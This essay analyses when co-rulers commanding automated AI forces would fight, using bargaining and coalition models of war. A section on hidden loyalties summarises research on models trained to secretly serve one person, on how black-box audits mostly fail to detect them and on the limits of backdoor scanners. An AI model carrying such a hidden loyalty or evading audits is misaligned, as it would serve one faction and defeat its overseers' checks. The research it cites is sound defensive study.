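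Forethought expects AI forces to have this effect, because a plotter could develop and command them without employing anyone who might blow the whistle. It also notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A co-ruler may therefore need to surprise only a small part of his rival's army.

Orders to machines can leak too, because they pass through computer systems that a rival may have broken into, whereas two colonels could talk in person. But the rival has to find the order and understand it in time. A human army might take days to mobilise, which gave its target time to prepare or negotiate. If an automated attack takes seconds, its target will have to let his own machines decide whether an alarm is real.

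### Hidden loyalties

A surprise attack would be most valuable if part of the enemy's army were already loyal to the attacker. Forethought compares an AI system that has a hidden loyalty with a human spy, except that an entire workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

A ruler who has a secretly loyal system in his rival's forces loses that advantage if the rival discovers it. Suppose A could win with probability 0.7 today, or 0.9 in a year, once the system has spread further through B's forces. With d at 0.1, attacking is worth 0.63 now and 0.81 later. If B finds the system first, A returns to an equal share of 0.5. Leaving aside what A receives during the year, waiting is better for him only if the chance of discovery is below 58 per cent. If he expects B to attack after discovering the system, and his own probability of winning would then be 0.4, the limit falls to 40 per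 cent.

Better detection can therefore bring an attack forward. If B announces that new audits will begin next year, A may strike this year. The risk of discovery doesn't create a motive to attack, but if A already intended to, it removes the reason to wait.

Researchers have built simple versions of such systems. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models of three sizes trained to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. When the auditors didn't know whom the models served, none of the fixed questioning techniques detected the loyalty. Once they knew, the best technique found it in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most of the others did worse. Inspecting the training data was more effective, because another AI system could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when they were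 a small share of the data.

No one has yet demonstrated more capable versions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say that simple backdoors, in which a particular signal sets off hidden behaviour, are already feasible. They think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone's benefit without such a signal, but that models might gain these in the near future. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its hidden master. A co-ruler would need something closer to this for a whole campaign, but a simple backdoor might be enough to halt an army for an hour.

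Attempts to detect hidden behaviour in models have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses, identified the behaviour in about 36 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

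*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly displayed their hidden behaviour. One requirement was that the behaviour appear in more than half of the situations designed to provoke it. Success on these models is therefore little evidence that the method would uncover a loyalty that almost never shows itself.

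Other methods inspect the model itself. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a predictable result. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), advanced AI agents can spot suspicious changes to a model, but reliable detection requires comparison with the original. A Microsoft researcher quoted there says no scan can prove a model safe. A co-ruler who kept the original could use it to discover later tampering, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was there from the start.

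Co-rulers would have one advantage over a company that checks its own models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific person gives defenders something definite to look for. A co-ruler in a group of five has four obvious suspects, and can test how his machines behave when each one's interests are at stake. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such targeted tests would help, but not enough to make anyone feel safe. He would also need an inspection system that none of the four had corrupted. All these tests used models far less capable than those the rulers would command, and methods for hiding loyalties and for detecting them could both improve.

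### Why a first strike might fail

Automation could also make surprise less useful. A ruler who spreads his robots and data centres over many sites is harder to disarm in one attack. If d in the table is 0.2 and a surprise attack can destroy only 10 per cent of his forces, the attacker wins 52.6 per cent of the time, well below the 62.5 per cent he needs. Dispersal does not protect against a software flaw that all the machines share, so a dispersed army would also need some variety in its software.

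Forces that survive an attack can also retaliate. Suppose B orders his machines to keep hunting A if B is killed. A may then still lose everything after a successful attack. In the example where attacking is worth 0.56 and peace 0.5, an 11 per cent chance of losing everything after a victory is enough to make A prefer peace. The weak point of such orders was always that officers had to stay loyal to a dead man, and B no longer needs them to. But he must convince A that the order exists without showing him how to cancel it.

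If the machines retaliate as soon as a sensor reports an attack, a faulty sensor can start a war. If enough of them would survive an attack to strike back, they can wait until the attack is confirmed. Dispersing the machines therefore makes false alarms less dangerous and real attacks less effective.

Doubts about loyalty can tempt a ruler to strike before a traitor does, but they may also hold him back by making him unwilling to rely on his own army. Suppose B could win with probability 0.7 by striking first, but thinks there is a one in four chance that a colleague has corrupted B's forces and that the attack would then fail. His chance of winning drops to about 0.53, and with d at 0.2 the attack is worth 0.42, less than the 0.5 he gets from peace.

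The speed of AI doesn't favour the attacker by itself, since defending systems can be just as fast. The balance between attack and defence is what matters. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) models conflict first with fixed levels of arms and then with levels the players choose. He finds that moving from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one takes the players out of a peaceful equilibrium. Nobody knows where automated forces would fall on that scale. Even if the balance favours defence, both rulers may have to keep spending to maintain it.

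### When peace costs more than war

Powell describes another cause of war that requires neither growing forces nor surprise. Rulers who deter each other must spend money on forces every year, but a ruler who eliminates his rival can stop.

In Powell's model, A and B have a combined income of 1 a year. They spend m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> on their forces and consume the rest. A ruler who decides to attack can first arm more heavily than he would in peacetime. The winner gets 1 − d a year from then on and consumes all of it, because he has nobody left to deter. If both rulers are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when

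d < m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub> + g(1 − d).

Here g is A's chance of winning if he arms for war and attacks, minus his chance if B arms and attacks. It plays the same role as 2f did earlier.

Suppose two equal rulers each receive 0.5 of the prize and spend 15 per cent of their share on guarding against the other. That leaves each with 0.425 to consume. If a fight would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each, so they do better by fighting, even though attacking first gains them nothing. If arming for war would also raise the attacker's chance of winning to 55 per cent, the attacker does better by fighting whenever the fight would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize.

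Powell counts this as a commitment problem. Both rulers would do best to disarm and consume the full 0.5, but neither can trust the other not to rearm and attack. Slantchev's lecture *Causes of War* (2005) instead lists the costs of peace as a fourth cause of war, alongside the usual three. Buying off the rival doesn't work on either account, because the expense comes from having a rival at all.

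Powell's historical example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought that a large enough American force would deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the United States might have to consider starting the war at the best moment. The United States went on paying for nearly four more decades and never launched that war, so a leader can take the argument seriously without acting on it. A nuclear war would also have had a very high d.

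For co-rulers, the risk of dying weakens the argument. If each counts his death as a loss of half the prize, a fight between the two equals is worth only 0.20, and they would have to spend more than 60 per cent of their income on guarding before fighting became attractive. Winning may also save less on guarding than it appears to. A ruler who still has to deter a foreign state, or three other colleagues, needs robots on guard even after winning one fight, so only the spending that the defeated rival made necessary counts in favour of attacking him.

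AI guards could remove the motive by making guarding cheaper. If its cost fell from 15 per cent of each ruler's income to 1.5 per cent, it would be far below a d of 0.1. But the overall cost falls only if a defensive robot becomes cheap relative to the attacking force it can stop, because attackers can also buy more robots when prices drop. If the price of every robot halves and both rulers buy twice as many, they spend as much as before and are no safer.

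Even then, fighting might also become less destructive. If d fell to 0.01, guarding at 1.5 per cent of income would again cost more than fighting. Cheaper guarding makes peace safer in this respect only if its cost falls faster than the damage a fight would do.

Co-rulers might save more by using the same robots as workers in peacetime and soldiers in war. They would then spend very little on standing forces, but either could arm almost overnight, which may increase g. Suppose they together spend only 2 per cent of the prize on guarding, while suddenly converting the factories would give an attacker a 58 per cent chance of winning. With d at 0.1, the right-hand side of Powell's condition is about 0.16. Fighting would again be more attractive than peace, this time because the robots could be turned into soldiers so quickly.

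## Stakes that cannot be divided

Two rulers can split money, land or computing power almost any way they like, but only one of them can be head of state. With p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, giving either ruler the whole stake falls outside the bargaining range, so whoever doesn't get the post would do better to fight.

Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes can cause war, but expects rulers to avoid the problem by offering payments or linking the issue to others. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can still take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars with each other by drawing lots for construction contracts.

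Slantchev gives an example in which two states dispute a territory worth $10 billion, made up of an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion. The stronger state can expect $4.5 billion from a war and the weaker one $2.5 billion, so whichever got only the river would fight. But if the stronger state takes the oil and pays the weaker one $1 billion, they end up with $7 billion and $3 billion, and neither wants a war. They could also set up a joint oil company and divide the shares.

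Such payments work only if the rulers have enough left to pay with. Suppose two equally strong rulers want a post that makes up a fraction s of everything they could fight over. The ruler who doesn't get the post can receive at most 1 − s, and a fight is worth (1 − d)/2 to him, so payment can satisfy him only if s is at most (1 + d)/2. That limit is 60 per cent of the total when d is 0.2 and 51 per cent when d is 0.02.

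Fearon thinks domestic politics is usually the reason rulers fail to find a compromise of this kind. In his example of the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, he supposes that nobody even proposed letting the candidates take turns, because alternating kings would have violated too many conventions. Princes had traded land fairly freely before nationalism made it harder for their successors. Co-rulers have no subjects whose opinion they must respect, so on this argument they should find compromise easier than modern governments do. They could agree to alternate as king, but they would have difficulty getting the first one to step down.

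### Powell's lottery

Powell argues that rulers who cannot divide the stakes or pay each other can still draw lots, which both prefer to war. A fight for the post is already a kind of lottery, worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Drawing lots at the same 60–40 odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. In general, A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d, so both gain whenever fighting destroys anything. The proof also covers rulers who love risk, whom Fearon had to leave out, because the draw offers them the same gamble without the damage.

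The odds of the draw need not exactly match the odds of winning a fight. Any draw that gives A a chance between 48 and 68 per cent is better for both rulers than fighting. A fair coin would work here, but if A's chance of winning a fight were 70 per cent, he could expect 0.56 from fighting and would refuse the coin. In general, the stronger ruler accepts a fair coin only if his chance of winning a fight is no more than 1/[2(1 − d)], which is 62.5 per cent when d is 0.2 and 51 per cent when it is 0.02.

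In Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), *When Parity Promotes Peace*, 180 students competed for a prize under similar conditions. The theory predicted that players 1.5 times as strong as their rivals would accept a fair coin toss and players four times as strong would refuse it. The coin toss reduced fighting in both cases, but even closely matched players sometimes fought. In this experiment, players who agreed to the toss were bound by its result.

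A co-ruler who lost the draw could still fight. If B loses and accepts the result, he gets nothing, but he can expect 0.32 from a fight. If A loses, he can expect 0.48 from a fight. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can still go to court. He therefore counts indivisibility as a commitment problem, because both rulers prefer the draw to war and lack only a way to hold each other to the result.

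*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to states, treats indivisible stakes as a less convincing cause of war because the states could draw lots. Drawing lots is a good answer to Fearon's question of whether a compromise exists, but the loser might still refuse to hand over a powerful AI system.

### How often losers comply

People sometimes accept a result they could profitably ignore. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 students play in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round a coin toss assigned a prize worth about $1 to one player, and if either player rejected the result, both spent money competing for the prize. A player who cared only about money could expect to gain a quarter of the prize by competing, so he should never have accepted a loss. Yet losers accepted 58 per cent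 of the time when everyone had to see the toss, and 78 per cent of the time when both players had paid a small fee to see it.

The fee may have worked by showing that a player meant to comply. But it also deterred most people. Both players paid it only 26 per cent of the time, and pairs in that version avoided conflict in 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 54 per cent when the toss was automatic.

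These results are encouraging, but a student who lost a toss could expect another one a minute later, and his partner couldn't eliminate him in the meantime. A co-ruler who loses a single draw for lasting control of a country has much more to gain by refusing the result and may never get another chance. A fee would also have to be very large to deter a ruler who intended to accept the result only if he won.

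Better technology can make the draw fair, though not binding. Suppose A and B each choose a long secret number and publish a coded fingerprint of it, which commits them to the number without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and add them up. If the last digit of the sum is 0 through 5, A gets the post. Otherwise, B does. As long as one of them chose at random, the odds are exactly 60–40, and anyone can check the result.

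B can then no longer claim that A rigged the draw, which might matter if he hoped to win other rulers to his side. But he still expects 0.32 from fighting and gets nothing if he accepts the result. He may also stop the draw before it finishes. If A reveals his number first, B can work out that he has lost and keep his own number secret. They can agree beforehand that refusing to reveal a number counts as losing, but B can break that agreement too.

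### Final authority over a decisive AI system

Rulers can share most of what a powerful AI system produces, and they can copy the system so that each has his own. But only one ruler can have the sole copy, or have final authority when they give a single system conflicting orders.

The rulers could divide that authority by requiring both to approve every important order. This works well until they disagree about something urgent. If a foreign state attacks and A wants to fight while B wants to negotiate, the system may do nothing. They could write instructions in advance, but only for cases they foresee. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, argues that no contract between political rivals can cover every situation, and that whoever decides what the contract leaves open can use that power to weaken the others. His solution is to let this power change hands.

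If the rulers took turns with sole control of a decisive system, the first could use his turn to make sure the other never got one. Payment fails for much the same reason. A could buy B's half of the authority with a promise of yearly income, then stop paying once the system had made A too strong for B to fight. The same problem arises with any concession that causes a jump in strength.

A draw might work better here than for a stake that gives its winner less power. If the winner became unbeatable at the moment of the draw, the loser would gain nothing by refusing to accept the result, and Powell's obstacle would disappear. Both rulers might agree to such a draw even if they expected the winner to kill the loser. If each counts his own death as a loss of 0.5, the draw is worth 0.40 to A and 0.10 to B, while a fight in which the loser also dies is worth 0.28 to A and 0.02 to B.

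This depends on the winner taking control immediately after the draw. If he needs two days to install the system on his robots, the loser has two days to attack. AI systems that could enforce a draw might close that gap, provided both rulers trusted them. Most rulers would surely rather keep joint control, however awkward, than stake their lives on one draw.

### The top position

A chairmanship is easier to make harmless. The rulers can let each member keep command of his own forces, give the whole group control of the budget, and leave the chairman with a casting vote, a residence and the honour of being first. They can then compensate the other members for not having these privileges. If the chairman also commands everyone's forces, the post raises the same difficulties as the decisive AI system.

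Rotation is more promising for a post with modest powers, because the rulers would survive each other's turns. Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by repeatedly tossing a coin. Losers accept the result if they have a good enough chance of winning later, and winners toss the coin again because refusing would provoke a violent fight. On this view, the prospect of a future turn can keep the peace without anyone to enforce it.

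Suppose two equal rulers take turns holding a post, switching every year. The holder receives 0.7 of that year's yield and the other receives 0.3. With δ at 0.95 and d at 0.2, each expects 8 from fighting. A ruler who has to wait a year for his turn expects 9.9 from continuing the rotation, so he waits.

Suppose A's year ends and he doesn't leave. If A were staying for good, B would get only 0.3 a year, worth 6 in total, and should fight, since fighting is worth 8. But A can apologise and promise to leave next year. If B believes him, accepting is worth 9.9. B would rather wait up to 14 years for his turn than fight, if he were sure it would come. A can see this, and he can make the same promise again next year.

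*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) uses this offer to "forgive and forget" to explain why elites seldom share power by taking turns or tossing coins. In its model, the masses are powerless, and only other members of the elite can remove a leader. If the arrangement is good enough to stop those out of office from attempting a coup, they will also accept the leader's offer to return to it after he refuses to step down, so their threat to punish him for staying is not credible.

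Elections solve this problem in the model, even though voters can't force anyone out. A leader who ignores an election becomes less popular, so he and his rival can't go back to the old arrangement. The rival now has better prospects at the next election and less reason to accept the leader's offer. This argument holds even if the rulers don't need the voters' labour or loyalty, so co-rulers could in principle keep elections just to decide whose turn it was. They would still have to agree on an honest count, and voters would have to know that a ruler had overstayed his turn. A ruler who controlled the news and the counting machines could prevent both.

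The first handover is likely to be the most dangerous. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) reports a study of about 3,000 elections since 1788, which found that incumbents who lost often stayed in office. Once a country had changed governments through an election, later incumbents were much more likely to lose and to leave. This may be partly because countries where the first incumbent left were already different. But co-rulers who had just taken power would have no record of handovers to rely on when their first chairman was due to leave.

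### Personal safety

Unlike a throne, safety can be shared, since both rulers can be safe at once. But it becomes indivisible if neither can feel safe while the other is armed. They can divide it to some extent by letting each keep enough guards and machines to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. Each may also accept a little more danger in return for a larger share of everything else, much as most people who take dangerous jobs do.

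But no payment is likely to persuade a ruler to accept near-certain death, since he wouldn't live to spend it. Taking turns disarming is no better, because the first to disarm may be killed before the other's turn. If they draw lots to decide who disarms, and the loser expects the winner to kill him, he loses 0.5 by accepting the result. Even B, who can expect only 0.02 from a fight after accounting for the risk of death, would rather fight than accept losing the draw.

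The same fear can end a rotating chairmanship that would otherwise last. A chairman may be willing to give up the residence and the casting vote, but not if his successor could have him arrested. He has more reason to step down if he keeps his own forces, although those forces also make it easier for him to stay in office.

### Claims that leave no room for compromise

Some scholars think indivisible stakes are more common than Fearon allows. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner argues that holy places are particularly prone to conflict because believers can't divide them, and he discusses the failure to settle the dispute over the Temple Mount before the clashes of 2000. Powell cites Hassner's argument that territory comes to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on, and Monica Toft's work, which attributes ethnic violence to indivisible territory.

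Goddard argues in *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009) that territory becomes indivisible because of how negotiators justify their claims. They choose arguments to win support, but an argument that appeals to one group may leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. Both sides can end up committed to demands that no division would satisfy, even though neither intended to make compromise impossible.

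A leader may also make a stake indivisible on purpose. Slantchev points out that if Israel declares Jerusalem indivisible and requires a referendum before anyone can give up part of it, its negotiators can truthfully say they cannot compromise. The tactic succeeds if the other side gives in, but if both sides use it, they may have nothing left to offer each other.

Most of this depends on followers. Voters can reject a referendum and believers can turn on a leader who gives away a shrine, but a co-ruler without a constituency can't plausibly say that his people would never forgive him. Hassner also treats followers as important to managing such disputes, since he thinks politicians need the help of religious leaders who can influence what a site means to believers. He finds that compromises reduced conflict in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*,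 which draws on the cognitive study of religion, also takes a fairly optimistic view of such disputes.

A ruler can still persuade himself that the system belongs to him alone. The founder of an AI company, for example, may come to believe that nobody else has any right to command what he created, and he may believe it more firmly after repeating it for ten years. What he has told the other co-rulers can also make compromise harder. If A won two of them over by arguing that only he could be trusted with the system, he would have trouble explaining why B should now have it every other year. The research on indivisible territory concerns leaders who had populations behind them, so it can't show how strong these effects would be in a group of five. I expect them to be weaker, although five people who see each other every week can also become very stubborn.

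### A ruler who refuses to gamble

Powell replies to this literature that even if some issues are harder to bargain over than others, that doesn't explain war, because the parties could still draw lots. But his proof assumes that they care only about who gets the stake and what fighting destroys. A ruler might also care how the stake is won or lost. He may think it honourable to lose his country in battle but contemptible to lose it on a coin toss.

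The rulers gain d in total by drawing lots instead of fighting, and they can adjust the odds to compensate whichever of them dislikes the draw more. So they will fight only if their combined distaste for the draw outweighs d. That would take strong feelings if d is 0.2, but mild embarrassment might be enough if d is 0.02.

Such feelings are probably unusual, even about political office. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields mention that some jurisdictions settle tied elections with a coin toss, and losers who refuse the result generally face the courts. For most co-rulers, an indivisible stake would lead to a fight only because nobody could make the loser comply or the incumbent leave. Indivisibility is a separate cause of fighting only when a ruler finds it unacceptable to settle the matter by chance and would refuse even if someone could enforce the result.

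## Coalitions among three or more rulers

Most of the fights considered so far have been between two rulers. When there are three, any two can combine against the third, and each must then share power with someone who has just helped to destroy a co-ruler.

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, argues that a bargaining range is guaranteed only when there are two players. He models three states that disagree about a policy and finds cases where no policy satisfies all three, even though they all know the facts and would keep an agreement. Each state has two possible targets, so it must prefer a compromise to war with either one. Gallop also calculates that international disputes with more than two participants became wars about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for disputes between two. Serious disputes probably attract more participants, so the extra participants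 may not be the cause of the higher rate.

Gallop's result does not extend to a prize that the players can divide, where his model always has a peaceful solution. Co-rulers would mostly be dividing prizes of this kind. But his basic model has each state fight for itself, and the danger for co-rulers is that two of them will fight together.

### Why a weak ruler might refuse to plot

The economist Gordon Tullock expected juntas to shrink to one man, either because the junta gradually excludes members who plot and fail or because one member's plot succeeds. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote this account. Their earlier paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, final version published in 2008), models how this process can stop.

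In the model, rulers form a coalition by mutual agreement. If the coalition is stronger than everyone outside it combined, it wins for certain and removes them. The survivors can then form new coalitions against each other. No ruler can commit to leaving his partners alone afterwards, so before joining, each considers whether his partners would later turn against him.

If two rulers are unequal in strength, the stronger removes the weaker. Three unequal rulers can last if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because his partner would then remove him. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues expected three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

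Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, give an example with four rulers, whose strengths are 20, 11, 7 and 3. Several plots would succeed, but each would ruin somebody whose help it needs:

| Plotters | Strength against the rest | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with one or two others | at least 23 against at most 18 | 20 is stronger than his remaining partners together and removes them |
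| 11, 7 and 3 | 21 against 20 | 11 is stronger than 7 and 3 together and removes them |

The weakest ruler is important despite his low strength. If he died of a heart attack, the strongest would face two rulers with a combined strength of only 18 (11 and 7), and would remove them both. A ruler growing stronger can be just as disruptive. If the third ruler's strength rose from 7 to 9, the three weaker rulers could throw out the strongest and then live together safely, since the two with strengths of 9 and 3 could together resist the one with 11.

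By the same reasoning, three rulers of nearly equal strength form a stable group. A group of four, five or six such rulers is unstable because three members can remove the rest and remain stable themselves, so five co-rulers should expect to lose two. A group of seven is stable because any majority within it would have four, five or six members and would itself break up.

### When the stronger side can lose

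Polborn and Polborn keep most of this model but make the outcome of a fight uncertain. If the attackers have combined strength a and the defenders d<sub>s</sub>, the attackers win with probability

a<sup>α</sup> / (a<sup>α</sup> + d<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>).

The exponent α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. At α = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, so if three rulers are equally strong, two of them together beat the third two times in three. At α = 2, they win four times in five. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the earlier model.

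Suppose three equally strong rulers each have a third of the prize in peace, and α = 2. If two attack the third, they win with probability 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8. If they then fight each other with even chances, each can expect 0.4 of the prize from the plot, compared with 0.33 from peace. Both gain by starting the war, even though they know that one of them will destroy the other if they win. The same is true at any finite α above 1.

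A large difference in strength can deter the weaker plotter, because he will probably lose the second fight. But refusing to join may not protect him. Suppose the strengths are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and α is 3. If the two weaker rulers attack the strongest, the weakest can expect only 0.11, so he prefers peace. However, the middle ruler can attack without his agreement. The weakest must then choose between joining, which is still worth 0.11, and facing whoever wins, which is worth 0.09. He joins, and the middle ruler can expect 0.39 instead of 0.30.

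This also threatens the group of four. If α is 8 and the ruler with strength 11 attacks the strongest, the other two do better by joining him than by waiting to face the winner. Together, the three win 60 per cent of the time. Even if the two helpers then unite against him, the attacker can expect 0.41 of the prize, compared with 0.27 in peace. The original group was safe partly because no ruler could start a fight without first finding willing partners.

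Polborn and Polborn find few stable trios. If α is below 1, the weakest ruler always attacks, because his chance of winning is greater than his share in peace. If α is above 1 and one ruler has more than half the strength, he attacks, even though the others unite against him. At α = 2, for instance, a ruler with 0.6 of the strength wins 69 per cent of the time. Otherwise, stability is most likely when the two weaker rulers together are only slightly stronger than the strongest. They also find that no combination of strengths is stable at both α = 1.2 and α = 3, and that practically none is stable when α is above 20.

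One trio that satisfies all the conditions has strengths of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 at α = 1.4. The weakest ruler could get 0.249 by joining the middle one in a plot, the middle ruler could get 0.298 by joining the strongest, and the strongest could get 0.443 by fighting the others one at a time. Each would get slightly more from peace, but by less than 0.01. If 0.02 of the strength moved from the middle ruler to the weakest, those two would both gain by attacking the strongest.

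These results may overstate how stable coalitions are. Polborn and Polborn compare each plot with a lasting peace, but a ruler who expects others to attack him later has less to lose by attacking now. They prove that a trio that fails their stability test is unstable under any order of moves, as long as every ruler is sure to get at least one chance to start a fight.

### How a cost of fighting can make a plot safer

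Polborn and Polborn's basic model leaves out the losses from fighting, which make agreement possible between two rulers. With three rulers, however, those losses also help the winners of a plot keep the peace with each other.

Suppose three equal rulers share a prize at α = 2, and each fight destroys a fraction d of it. If two of them defeat the third, these equal survivors would rather split what remains than destroy more of it by fighting again. Each plotter therefore expects 0.4(1 − d), so the plot is worthwhile until d reaches 0.17. If the two winners were certain to fight each other, each plotter would expect 0.4(1 − d)², and the plot would stop being worthwhile once d reached 0.09.

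Polborn and Polborn illustrate this with strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at α = 2.2. In their version, a fight destroys a fraction of the original prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning, so an even fight destroys half of it and a lopsided one destroys little. The strongest ruler now gains by attacking the weakest. The middle ruler stays out because he expects the strongest to leave him alone afterwards.

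Their own conditions for an attack imply that this trio is unstable when fighting costs nothing, although they describe it as stable. The strongest ruler could attack the middle one first. He would win that fight 62 per cent of the time and then beat the weakest 97 per cent of the time, so he could expect 0.60 instead of 0.50. The weakest wouldn't intervene, because he would survive 3.5 per cent of the time by waiting and 2.3 per cent by helping the middle ruler.

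| The strongest attacks | If fighting costs nothing, he expects | If fighting is costly, he expects |
|---|---|---|
| the weakest | 0.50, because the middle ruler joins the weakest | 0.525, because the middle ruler stays out |
| the middle ruler | 0.60, because the weakest stays out | 0.36 |

In this example, the cost of war changes which ruler is attacked rather than making a stable trio unstable. The broader point still holds, because attacking the weakest ruler becomes attractive only when fighting is costly. But if the survey of stable trios missed other attacks of this kind, stable trios are even rarer than reported.

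Polborn and Polborn also assume that rulers don't mind risk, and they expect that caution would make peace easier. Fear of death would have a similar effect. Suppose two of three equal rulers plot at α = 2, destroy nothing and trust each other to split the prize. Each expects 0.4 of the prize but has a 20 per cent chance of dying. If he counts his death as a loss of half the prize, the plot is worth 0.30 to him, slightly less than the third he gets in peace. At α = 3, the chance of dying is 11 per cent and the plot is worth 0.39, so he joins.

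### Can the rulers buy off every plot?

The most important restriction in Polborn and Polborn's model is that no ruler can offer another anything to avoid a fight. A ruler who learns that two colleagues are plotting must wait to see what they do. In practice, he would offer one of them something.

That is not always enough to keep the peace. Suppose again that there are three equal rulers and α = 2, and that fighting destroys 0.1 of the prize. Any two who trust each other can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 between them from attacking the third. To keep them peaceful, they must together receive at least 0.72, which leaves the third at most 0.28. The same limit applies to each ruler, because any two could join against the other. Three shares of at most 0.28 add up to at most 0.84, but there is 1 to divide. Every division of the whole prize therefore gives at least one ruler more than 0.28, which makes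 that ruler a target for the other two.

Three equal rulers can find a safe division only if fighting destroys enough:

| α | Two equal rulers beat a third with probability | Fighting must destroy at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | nothing |
| 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.33 |

For two equal rulers, any loss from fighting is enough to make a safe division possible, whatever the value of α. Most of the rise in the threshold comes from adding a third ruler, and further rulers add little. With five equal rulers at α = 2, the threshold is 0.15. Unequal strengths can make a deal easier. For three rulers with strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at α = 2.2, the threshold is about 0.09. Allowing bargains therefore removes the extreme fragility of Polborn and Polborn's model if fighting is fairly destructive. If machines could remove a ruler while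 wrecking only 2 per cent of the country, three equal rulers would have no safe division unless α was very close to 1.

*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray 2010) proves a similar result in a model where everyone knows the facts and society can commit to payments. Payments that satisfy one group may leave another with reason to fight, and there may be no way to satisfy them all.

In Ray's model, groups choose how hard to fight, and the threat to peace comes from small groups. Members of a small group try harder because each gets more if the group wins. Suppose five equal groups share a prize and the burden of effort rises with its square. By Ray's formula, a group that fights the other four together makes twice as much effort per person as they do and wins a third of the time. After subtracting the burden of that effort, it can expect 0.22 of the prize. If all five groups demand that much, their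 demands total 1.11 times the prize, so no division satisfies them all unless fighting also destroys at least a tenth of it. Co-rulers whose machines already work at full capacity could not outdo their rivals by trying harder, so this danger may be smaller for them.

Ray finds that a variety of possible conflicts makes peace harder when the prize is divisible and easier when it is a public good, such as the supremacy of one religion. Gallop finds that disputes over policy are dangerous but disputes over divisible goods are not. Their findings differ partly because they model fighting differently. In Gallop's model, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the strength involved, as when α = 1, so teaming up gives no advantage. In Ray's model, a small group can win more often than its size would suggest.

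The calculation for equal rulers assumed that plotters could trust each other, but in the group with strengths 20, 11, 7 and 3, distrust keeps the peace. If the strongest ruler could bind himself never to attack the second, those two would remove the others at once, and the second ruler's share would rise from 27 to 35 per cent. A strong ruler might also win over a partner by giving up some of his strength. Better ways to keep promises can therefore make a ruling group less safe if members can use them for private deals as well as for deals that include everyone.

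### What automation might do to α

Nobody has measured α for human armies in a way that would carry over to robots. Large armies have sometimes lost to small ones because their soldiers panicked, deserted or waited to see who was winning. Obedient machines do none of these things, so automation could raise α. Commanders with better forecasts would also attack less often because they misjudged the odds, although this would have more effect on who fights than on who wins.

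Automation could also lower α. If one flaw in the software can disable an entire army, a ruler with few robots and a good hacking team may beat a ruler with many more. Size would then matter less, and the weakest ruler would have the most to gain from a fight. Polborn and Polborn think α is more likely to be above 1, but they base that on casual observation.

Their formula also treats allied forces as one force. But two co-rulers who plan to attack a third might not want to connect their systems, since either could use the connection to plant something in the other's system for later use. If two equal allies at α = 2 lose more than 29 per cent of their combined strength by keeping their systems apart, they win less than two-thirds of the time and no longer gain from attacking, so their suspicion of each other would protect the third ruler.

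Economists disagree about how much alliances depend on such advantages. Garfinkel (2003), in *Group Formation*, cites models by Skaperdas and Noh in which three unequal individuals form an alliance only if the technology of conflict favours fighting together, but she also cites her own work suggesting that this condition may not be necessary. A low α would therefore give little assurance that rulers won't plot together.

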